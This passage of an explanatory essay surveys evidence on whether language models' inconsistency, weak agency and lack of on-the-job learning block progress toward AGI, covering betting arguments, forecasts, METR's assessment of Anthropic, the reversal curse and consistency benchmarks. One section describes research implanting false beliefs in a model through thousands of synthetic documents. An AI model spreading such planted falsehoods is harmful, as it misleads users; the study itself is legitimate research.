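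Such prices can come from a model whose underlying probabilities are sensible. Suppose it gives equal weight to two forecasts, one putting the chance of rain at 60% and the other at 50%, and picks one at random each time it answers. If it is asked about rain in one conversation and about no rain in another, a quarter of the time it will use the 60% forecast for the first and the 50% forecast for the second, so its answers will be 60% for rain and 50% for no rain. In another quarter of cases, the answers will be 50% for rain and 40% for no rain, and a bettor can buy both tickets from the model for $0.90 and collect $1.

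Always giving the most likely answer would fix this example, but Goldstein shows that it doesn't work in general. His numbers can describe a horse race in which the model is unsure which of three forecasts is right.

| Weight the model gives the forecast | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent, because the last figure is the sum of the two before it. For horse A, the model gives 30%, the answer with the most weight in that column. For horse B, it gives 40%. But for whether one of the two will win, it gives 30%, because two forecasts with a combined weight of 0.6 have that figure. With tickets that pay $100, it buys A for $30 and B for $40, and sells "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever the result, because if either horse wins, the $100 it collects goes to the buyer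 of the third ticket.

A person with the same doubts would do better to take a weighted average of the forecasts. That gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for either, and the first two do add up to the third.

Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Say a model puts a weight of 0.4 on the ranking A, B, C, with the most preferred option first, and 0.2 on each of three others: B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Rankings with A above B have a total weight of 0.6, as do those with B above C and those with C above A. In separate conversations, the model will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Anyone can charge it a small fee for each swap until it has the option it started with and less money. A software agent would make a similar mistake if it moved a project from one database to a second, then to a third, and then back to the first, paying for each conversion.

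According to an influential view in philosophy, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain what it does. Goldstein doesn't demand perfect coherence, because people also have inconsistent preferences. But he thinks people generally act on what they believe and want, and that their lapses are noise or specific biases. He thinks a language model's lapses come from its normal operation, which is to output likely text, and that the probabilities of the text explain its behaviour better than any set of desires. He leaves open how common these lapses are and suggests measuring them. He thinks being coherent as often as people are might be enough for a model to count as having beliefs and desires.

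The "never" in Goldstein's title depends on the model continuing to spread probability over several answers. He argues that it will, because training to predict varied text rewards this. Later training can reduce the spread. If a developer scores a model's forecasts by their squared error, the model does best by always giving the average, which is 55% in the rain example. Reinforcement learning on correct answers can also concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer. So Goldstein describes a real way for models to be incoherent, but developers don't have to leave it in place.

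### The agent of the model and the agent of the context

Both kinds of loss depend on asking the questions in separate conversations. Within one conversation, everything said so far is part of the text that the model continues. A model that has already put the chance of rain at 60% can use that figure to answer 40% for no rain. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be coherent across all its conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one. He accepts that an agent of the context could in principle be coherent.

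For a task that fits in one conversation, this largely answers his own challenge, although it makes coherence possible without guaranteeing it. Claude lost track of the puzzle pieces in Sotala's test within a single conversation. The answer is weaker for longer work, because a project lasting months won't fit in one context, so a scaffold has to start new ones and pass notes between them. A note such as "chance of rain: 60%" can keep the next agent consistent with the last, but if the notes omit why the team rejected the second database, the next agent may choose it again.

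Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that notes can reduce this problem but can't remove it. They say an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent during a task and after a restart, and have no contradictory properties or goals. Language models undermine these conditions partly because they are random and sensitive to wording. They also retain nothing from one exchange to the next, and they receive the world as text, so a misleading description can change how they represent their situation.

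Perrier and Bennett regard a memory store as just more text for the model to read. The model can contradict what is stored, and when two agents share one store or one agent switches between several, it can become unclear how many agents there are. They suspect that these problems come with versatility, and that making a model rigid enough to be a stable agent would make it less versatile.

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies change too. They reply that a person persists however anyone describes them, and a company persists because the law reliably treats it as the same company. But the company is an awkward example for them because it survives complete changes of staff by carrying over its contracts, accounts and procedures, and a scaffold could similarly carry over an AI agent's records. Developers would still need confidence that the model will follow those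 records, which depends on how often it departs from them, and the paper reports no experiments on this. Perrier and Bennett call the effect on agency largely an empirical question, and want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before and during use.

### Persistence and discernment

Some critics think this argument focuses on the wrong ability. They argue that persistence can hardly be a bottleneck when a few lines of code can restart a model whenever it stops and tell it to keep going until the job is done. In their view, models also have plenty of ideas but lack the discernment to tell which of their attempts deserve more work.

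Ruthenis had an answer to the claim that persistence is easy to add. In early 2023 programmers built AutoGPT, which ran a language model in such a loop, and it achieved little. He argued that if the models had contained any rudimentary agency, even this crude loop would have brought it out. That conclusion was hasty, because the same basic loop works far better with later models that developers have trained to use tools. AutoGPT's failure was therefore evidence about the models of 2023.

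A better reply is that discernment is part of agency, because an agent must judge its own efforts to notice errors and change a failing plan. A model that keeps trying increasingly hopeless repairs to the same broken program is persistent but lacks this judgment. The critics have therefore identified which part of agency is scarce, and the bottleneck claim still holds in a narrower form.

Ruthenis had made much the same point about discernment. He thought models seemed clever in brainstorming because the user did the choosing. Picking the best of eight suggestions takes only three bits of information (2³ = 8), but ten such choices in a row create 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible paths, and a model that chose at random would almost never find the best one. He claimed that models left to themselves did no better than chance at picking the obviously right idea. He wrote that this problem had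 looked easy to fix since GPT-3.5 but had not turned out to be.

Scaffolds can supply some discernment. Google's AI co-scientist, for example, generates scientific hypotheses, checks them against published work and ranks them. People often begin with slow comparisons like these too, but with practice they learn to judge quickly. A model that doesn't learn from its work has to make the slow comparison every time. This is one reason people who stress continual learning and people who stress agency often worry about the same failures.

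How people work with agents also suggests that discernment is scarcer than persistence. Early in 2026, Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* described how its author had built a large set of personal software tools with Claude Code without editing or even looking at the code. He thought this had not been possible before Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025. He still used his high-level design experience to guide the agents. Alpöge likewise steered the early work on the Riemann hypothesis, but by his account Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

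## The case that progress is gradual or the obstacle is overstated

Much of the evidence for either gap is a list of tasks that models could not do at the time, and such lists have quickly gone out of date. Some researchers conclude that there is no barrier and that errors are becoming rarer. Others say that general intelligence never required perfect consistency. Still others agree that models lack something essential, but think it is the ability to keep learning as they work.

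### Steady improvement that looks sudden

If a task counts as done only when every step is right, a model that gets each step wrong 20% of the time, independently, will complete a 20-step task in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰). The table shows how this completion rate changes if developers halve the error rate with each new model.

| Errors per step | 20-step tasks finished | 100-step tasks finished |
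|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% |

The improvement is the same from each row to the next. But someone who tests only 20-step tasks will see one model fail and another, two models later, often succeed. Someone who tests that later model on 100-step tasks will still see it fail almost every time, and may conclude that there is a barrier.

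Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made the classic version of this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported that some abilities, such as arithmetic with long numbers, were missing from small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the arithmetic of models in the GPT-3 family, giving partial credit for nearly correct answers, the scores rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them harshly enough.

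The best reply is that pass-or-fail scores are often the ones that matter, since a tax return with one wrong figure is wrong. The arithmetic also assumes that the model gets each step right at least some of the time. If one step requires remembering what a client said last month, and the model never can, it will always fail the whole task, however much it improves at the other steps.

Gradual progress is also compatible with the weak form of the bottleneck claim, because an ability can improve steadily and still be the last to reach human level. The argument from gradual progress works better against the inference that a model needs a new method because it fails at long tasks.

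### How the forecasts turned out

If the gaps were barriers, forecasts of steady progress should have proved too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though their forecasts held up well if "six months" was read as six to 18 months.

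Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but two of his five formal ones were much too low. He expected models to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to be three hours by the end of 2026, and agents reached that in April.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Those are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's AI solved one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Two months later, Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

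Todd thinks part of his mistake was misjudging how much progress a small gain represented. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points will therefore predict too low a score.

"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. These forecasters also underestimated progress, but by much less.

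Most of these forecasts concern tests with checkable answers and are poor evidence about whether models can do a whole job. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth argued in July 2025 that language models improve more slowly at tasks that need more agency, but by late 2025 he had largely stopped expecting the obstacles to last. He wrote that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could scale. He had also doubted that reinforcement learning would work with the same techniques that had produced fluent text, but it did. He now thought that AI companies could consistently turn money into new abilities, and he suspected that wishful thinking had kept him from seeing how good they were at overcoming the obstacles he was counting on.

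He still had some reservations. He had seen no very convincing original insights from language models, and he thought their biggest weakness was still long sequences of decisions, as in Pokémon. He acknowledged that his earlier self might turn out to be right. But after he lost a bet because Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than he expected, he wrote that very short timelines were more likely than not.

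Models' weakness at Pokémon did not last long. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after several months and about 112,000 steps. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, not far from what a ten-year-old might need.

One person's change of mind is weak evidence about AI, but Wyeth's is stronger evidence than most because he had said in advance what would persuade him and he gave up a view he had hoped was true. He also concluded that his expertise in the mathematical theory of agents might not help much with predictions about AI, which is a reason for caution about theoretical arguments on either side.

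### Whether AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They assumed that humans have general intelligence, and started from a common definition of it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. No individual can do all of these tasks, and nobody does them perfectly. The four argued that current language models already qualify by the standard that people apply to each other. The blog post *Well, That Happened Fast* quotes their conclusion that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved".

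Chen and his colleagues did not think a lack of agency changed this, since an oracle that speaks only when asked a question could still be intelligent. A few weeks earlier, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital had also declared that AGI was here, but on the grounds that agents could now carry out long tasks. The two declarations don't amount to a consensus, because Sequoia's depends on agency, which the *Nature* comment treats as optional.

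Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, had argued against this kind of claim two months before the comment appeared, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He defined AGI as something like the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought companies would spend trillions on software that could really replace them. He estimated that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low.

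That gap has narrowed to a factor of a few hundred, since by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Revenue also understates AI's ability if competition pushes the price of AI work far below a human wage. But a firm that could replace a $100,000 employee with AI for $1,000 would have a strong incentive to do so, and few firms have done it.

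Patel admitted that he was moving the goalposts. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his old idea of intelligence was incomplete. A defender of the *Nature* comment could answer that no system will ever satisfy a definition that changes after each success.

The disagreement is over what "almost all" means. Learning an unfamiliar job over several months is one item on a list of thousands of cognitive tasks, and a system could fail at it and still do almost all the rest. But nearly every adult can do it, and most employment depends on it. Anyone who weights each task by how much else depends on it will probably agree with Patel.

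People contradict themselves too, so Chen and his colleagues are right about consistency even if they are wrong about AGI. Patel doesn't dispute this; his complaint is about a different ability.

### What a worker learns in six months

Patel made that complaint in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing his show. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which are short and involve only text.

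A new human editor may not do much better than a model at first. But the editor learns what audiences respond to, what excites Patel, and how to work faster. After six months, the editor knows things about the channel that nobody has written down. A model is no better after six months than on its first day, unless the developer releases a new one.

This is because a language model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these stay fixed while people use it. A model can still learn within a conversation. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next one improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

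Developers can't simply keep training a network, because when it adjusts its weights to learn something new, it can overwrite what it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain divides the work of learning between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which changes gradually.

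A scaffold can give the model written notes instead. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next a page of instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were. Even in programming, where text captures most of what matters, he found that Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimisation because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

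Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that people and models differ in degree in how they learn on the job. He thought people learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same for a model. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but they were improving at both. He also thought that something other than learning was holding models back in most useful work. In programming, they usually failed because they were poor agents or got confused, which makes agency the more urgent gap.

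Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that models probably don't need to learn as people do (summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, 2026). He expected learning within a context to fall between human short-term and long-term learning. If a context could hold six months of work, the model might not need to change its weights.

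Patel answers this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, arguing that a context that stores everything keeps growing with each user and task, while people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. Amodei remarked that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, and Patel took this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones.

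The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that developers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel did not think they had by late November, when he said that GPT-6 still could not be his video editor. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes the more easily checked prediction that after a month of working for customers, an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, with no change to the underlying model.

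### What Patel no longer believes

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December he mocked the idea that automated researchers would find the missing method first. He thought it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

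Eleven months later he had accepted a version of that idea. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Models' results in mathematics persuaded Patel. He had once asked Amodei why models that knew so much didn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries, and they had since done so hundreds of times. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that models can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks models are even better suited to AI research, because developers mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter,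 which an experiment can show.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that the lack of basic learning abilities makes models less productive, but he no longer infers that AGI must be far off. An ability missing from one model need not limit the company that is building the next one. Present models might help to find a method for continual learning even though they cannot learn continually themselves.

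One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to define a measure of progress that models can't exploit, and that turning vague aims into such measures is most of the work. Patel suggested several, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Text prediction is a weak measure because models got better at it for years without learning to do the job of Patel's editor. The video game is a better one because it tests how quickly a model learns, but it gives feedback within seconds, while an employer may take months.

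### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for limits on the company's progress, rather than for abilities its models lack. In its assessment, published on 5 November 2026, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

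METR then considered whether computing power for training and experiments, data, or the supply of better algorithms might hold back further progress over the next 12 months. It "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

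Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, from METR's full report of about 100 pages. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

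The public evidence is open to dispute. Ord argues that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he estimates that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

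In the same assessment, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet overall progress only doubled. This gap suggests that something is already limiting the gains. One possible explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If it makes 55% of the research work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole takes 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half the time. Even if AI did its share instantly, progress would reach only about 2.2 times the old rate until AI could also speed up the rest. Another possible explanation is that staff overestimated their productivity, as the figures came from interviews and informal polls.

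METR's finding provides little evidence about whether models lack an ability that AGI needs. None of the possible bottlenecks METR examined was an ability, and it estimated the speed-up only for well-specified tasks. Anthropic could double its pace again on such tasks while its models still couldn't learn a job. The finding is better evidence against the idea that weak consistency or agency is already slowing AI development.

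The report still changed some minds. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong to expect a much smaller speed-up, and that the report had made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely than he had thought before. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Both men were reacting to the same partly redacted report, so their changes of mind are not independent evidence.

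Other forecasters still disagree more widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### From past obstacles to the next one

Much of this optimism rests on the inference that AI will overcome this obstacle because it overcame earlier ones. The writer Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, agrees that AI has often done things shortly after people said it never would. But he asks where the economic growth and the job losses are.

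Patel's December 2025 essay shows that the same record supports a less hopeful inference. General understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning had each seemed to be the obstacle to AGI. Developers solved each well enough to meet the old expectations, but each time something else turned out to be missing.

The record of past obstacles supports both sides of the argument equally. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has happened on all *n* occasions has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of happening next time. All three obstacles considered here have been overcome, which gives an 80% chance that the next one will be too. But each was followed by another obstacle, which gives an 80% chance that the next one will be as well. Neither estimate is reliable, because three hand-picked cases are not a fair sample, and people who list overcome obstacles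 tend to leave out the ones that remain.

Reasoning was an earlier obstacle, and it improved because models could practise on a huge number of problems that a program could mark. In his essay on learning on the job, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel points out that a model also needs to be able to repeat the task thousands of times under the same conditions. A program can easily check whether an online order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, so developers have to build copies of websites. Patel thinks this is one reason progress on computer use has been slow.

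Past progress is a good reason to expect fewer contradictions on logic puzzles and similar problems, because developers can make as many of them as they like. It is a much weaker guide to abilities that come only from experiences developers can't rerun a thousand times, such as an election, a court case, or an editor's first six months at a particular company. That would change if AI researchers, human or artificial, found a way for models to learn from far fewer attempts.

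## Whether models contradict themselves less than before

If developers are closing the consistency gap, newer models should contradict themselves less often than older ones. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers, by comparing a model's answers with each other. But they have rarely run the same test on several generations of models. Much of the detailed work also uses models whose weights anyone can download, which are usually smaller and older than the most capable models available.

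### Four tests for contradiction

Suppose a model gives the following made-up answers about a city's building projects, each in a separate conversation.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the bridge open by June? | 55% |
| Will the bridge fail to open by June? | 40% |
| Will the bridge open by December? | 50% |
| Will the tunnel open by June? | 70% |
| Will the bridge and the tunnel both open by June? | 20% |
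| Which will open first, the tunnel or the bridge? | The tunnel |
| Which will open first, the bridge or the station? | The bridge |
| Which will open first, the station or the tunnel? | The station |

Under the negation test, the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 100%. The model's 55% and 40% add up to only 95%.

The implication test requires P(B) to be at least P(A) when A implies B. A bridge that opens by June has also opened by December, so a model that answers 55% for June and 50% for December fails the test.

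The conjunction test sets two limits on the chance that A and C are both true. That chance can't be higher than the chance of either one alone, and 20% is within this limit. But it also can't be lower than P(A) + P(C) − 1. If the bridge has a 45% chance of being late and the tunnel 30%, the chance that at least one is late is at most 75%, so the chance that both are on time must be at least 25%.

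The last three answers fail the test for transitive order. If the tunnel opens before the bridge and the bridge before the station, the station can't open before the tunnel. One way to score such answers is to count how many must be reversed to make the order possible, which here is one of the three.

Applying the rules one at a time can understate a contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead look for the bets that guarantee the largest profit against the model's figures, as Goldstein did in his argument about incoherence. Suppose a bettor pays 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge fails to open by June, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it opens by December. At least one ticket must pay out, so the bettor makes at least 10 cents on tickets with a combined face value of $2, or 5 cents per dollar. Exploiting the negation error alone would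 make half as much. This profit rate also measures how incoherent the answers are, because removing every contradiction would require changing at least one of the model's percentages by 5 points or more.

### Facts that models fail to connect

A model can also accept a fact but miss what follows from it, without contradicting itself. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) calls a model coherent if the statements it treats as probable are compatible, and complete if it also treats as probable whatever those statements imply. Cherniak's argument about finite minds rules out perfect completeness, but earlier models missed some surprisingly basic implications.

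Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. They then reversed the questions it had answered correctly, asking, for instance, who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. GPT-4 got only 33% of these right, even though it had ten attempts at each and one correct answer was enough.

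GPT-4 may have read more sentences about Tom Cruise's mother than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. To rule this out, "The Reversal Curse" trained GPT-3 on invented facts that it saw in only one direction, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. Larger models and more paraphrases of each fact didn't help. A model that had the sentence in its prompt could reverse it easily, so the problem lay in how training had stored the fact.

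How a model is trained affects how well it does on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one such task for GLM, which was trained to fill gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which was trained only to predict what comes next. Further training (fine-tuning) with a different method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also reports large improvements from training models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact.

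A similar failure occurs when a question requires combining two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact separately. They could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they first wrote down who the spouse was, but they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

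Models could answer at once if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, or if one fact was real and already familiar. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

One suspected cause was the order of the model's layers. A model processes text through its layers in sequence, so it has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If training stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into a Llama model's earlier layers and the birthplaces into later ones, but the model still failed to combine them. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives a different explanation. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but the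 second step needs Hay represented as a person the model has stored facts about. When the researchers stored the new facts in the form the second step uses, the model combined them more often than facts it had already learned.

It is unclear how much of either problem remains in the best models. On questions about real people and places, Balesni and colleagues found signs that the two-fact gap shrinks as models grow, although larger models may also have memorised more of the combined answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them. Nobody seems to have published a test that trains the frontier models of 2026 on invented facts and checks for either failure.

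### Training models on consequences

Akyürek and colleagues tried to fix such omissions by training a model on its own deductions. They give the model a seed text and have it generate statements that the text implies or contradicts. The model then judges which of these are likely to be true together, and they train it on those. For example, a model can infer from the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" that the UK is famous for country music. That seed is false, so if a developer has the model treat it as true, the method will spread the error.

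Later experiments show how far a false fact can spread. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treated it as true. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

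The model generally used the implanted facts in such tasks, and it kept to most of them when another AI spent four turns arguing against them. An older method, which edits particular weights directly, often changed one consequence of a fact but not the others. But the new method worked poorly for facts that contradicted basic science. Training a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law caused a contradiction in the strict sense, because the model used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text about it.

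The model may not have worked out every consequence itself, because the documents described a whole imagined world, including some effects of the false fact. The variety of documents also contributed a lot to the fact's spread. A model that gets a new fact from a single sentence has less information to work with.

Knowing related facts also seems to help a model keep a true belief. However, a model can abandon a correct answer even after giving it consistently. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

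Xu and colleagues then tested four open models of about that size on 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions. In one stress test, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on facts where it knew the related answers well and by 28.8 points where it knew them poorly. For a version of the model that reasons in writing, the falls were smaller, at 11.3 and 22.6 points. However, the score for related questions counts correct answers, not just compatible ones, so some of the difference between the two groups of facts may come from how much a model knows about a subject. Xu and colleagues also trained models to keep an answer across different contexts, which made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle.

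Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their betting measure as a reward in training. A program can calculate the guaranteed profit exactly from a set of answers, even if nobody will know the outcomes for ten years. Consistency is therefore verifiable, so reinforcement learning should work well for it. Nobody seems to have published results from any of these methods on a frontier model, although AI companies may use similar ones without saying so.

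### Size and written reasoning

The most direct evidence on reasoning models comes from Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They asked 12 models to compare every pair in a set, for example which of two artworks came first or which of two US states is further east. A model can get some dates wrong and still count as consistent if its answers fit into a single order. The researchers asked about each pair both ways round, so a model that always answered "before" would get the worst possible score, 100%.

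They also described an imaginary map as a chain of directions from one place to the next, and gave ten family relationships from which the model had to infer the rest. The scores on these two tasks are error rates, because the descriptions determine the right answers. The table shows percentages for six of the models, and lower is better.

| Model | Trained to reason in writing | Art dates (contradictions) | US states, east to west (contradictions) | Chain of directions, east to west (errors) | Family tree (errors) |
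|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.4 | 0.4 | 81.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 3.7 | 0.4 | 26.7 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 4.2 | 0.9 | 72.7 | 13.7 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 14.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 23.9 | 88.2 | 76.2 | 68.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 55.8 | 35.4 | 79.8 | 33.3 |

DeepSeek's two large models, V3 and R1, make the best comparison because the company built R1 by training V3's base model to reason. R1 contradicted itself less than half as often as V3 on art dates and made a third as many errors on the chain of directions. Reasoning helps most when the model has to combine several given facts. It helps less when the model recalls the facts poorly, which may be why o4-mini, a small model, did worse than GPT-4o on art dates but far better on the chain.

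Reasoning didn't reliably make the small Llama models more consistent, and large models weren't always consistent either. Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, contradicted itself on about 80% of the comparisons between states. Many models ordered places wrongly from east to west simply because they mishandled negative longitudes. Other failures were stranger. For example, R1's answers made the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

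Two studies from September 2026 give more recent evidence on open models, though not on the best ones. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B texts that each belonged to exactly one of three categories, and asked separately whether a text belonged to a category and whether it did not. With written reasoning switched off, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by 29 percentage points on average. The researchers took these probabilities from how likely the model's first word was to be "yes" or "no". When the model instead wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average difference fell to 12 points.

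Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of 12 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained a small program to estimate from this activity whether a model treated a statement as true, false or neither. They then repeated this for statements of the form "Given x, P", to see whether the model still treated P as true alongside its other beliefs. If a model treats "Oslo is in Norway" as true but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Norway is less secure than the first result alone suggests.

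At most 0.21% of the pairs were perfectly coherent, but even a tiny mismatch counted as a failure, so this figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical uses of drugs and 6.2 for definitions of words. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers consistently predicted how stable a model's beliefs were. The study can't show what newer training has changed, because all 12 models came out between February 2024 and March 2025.

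### Frontier models in 2026

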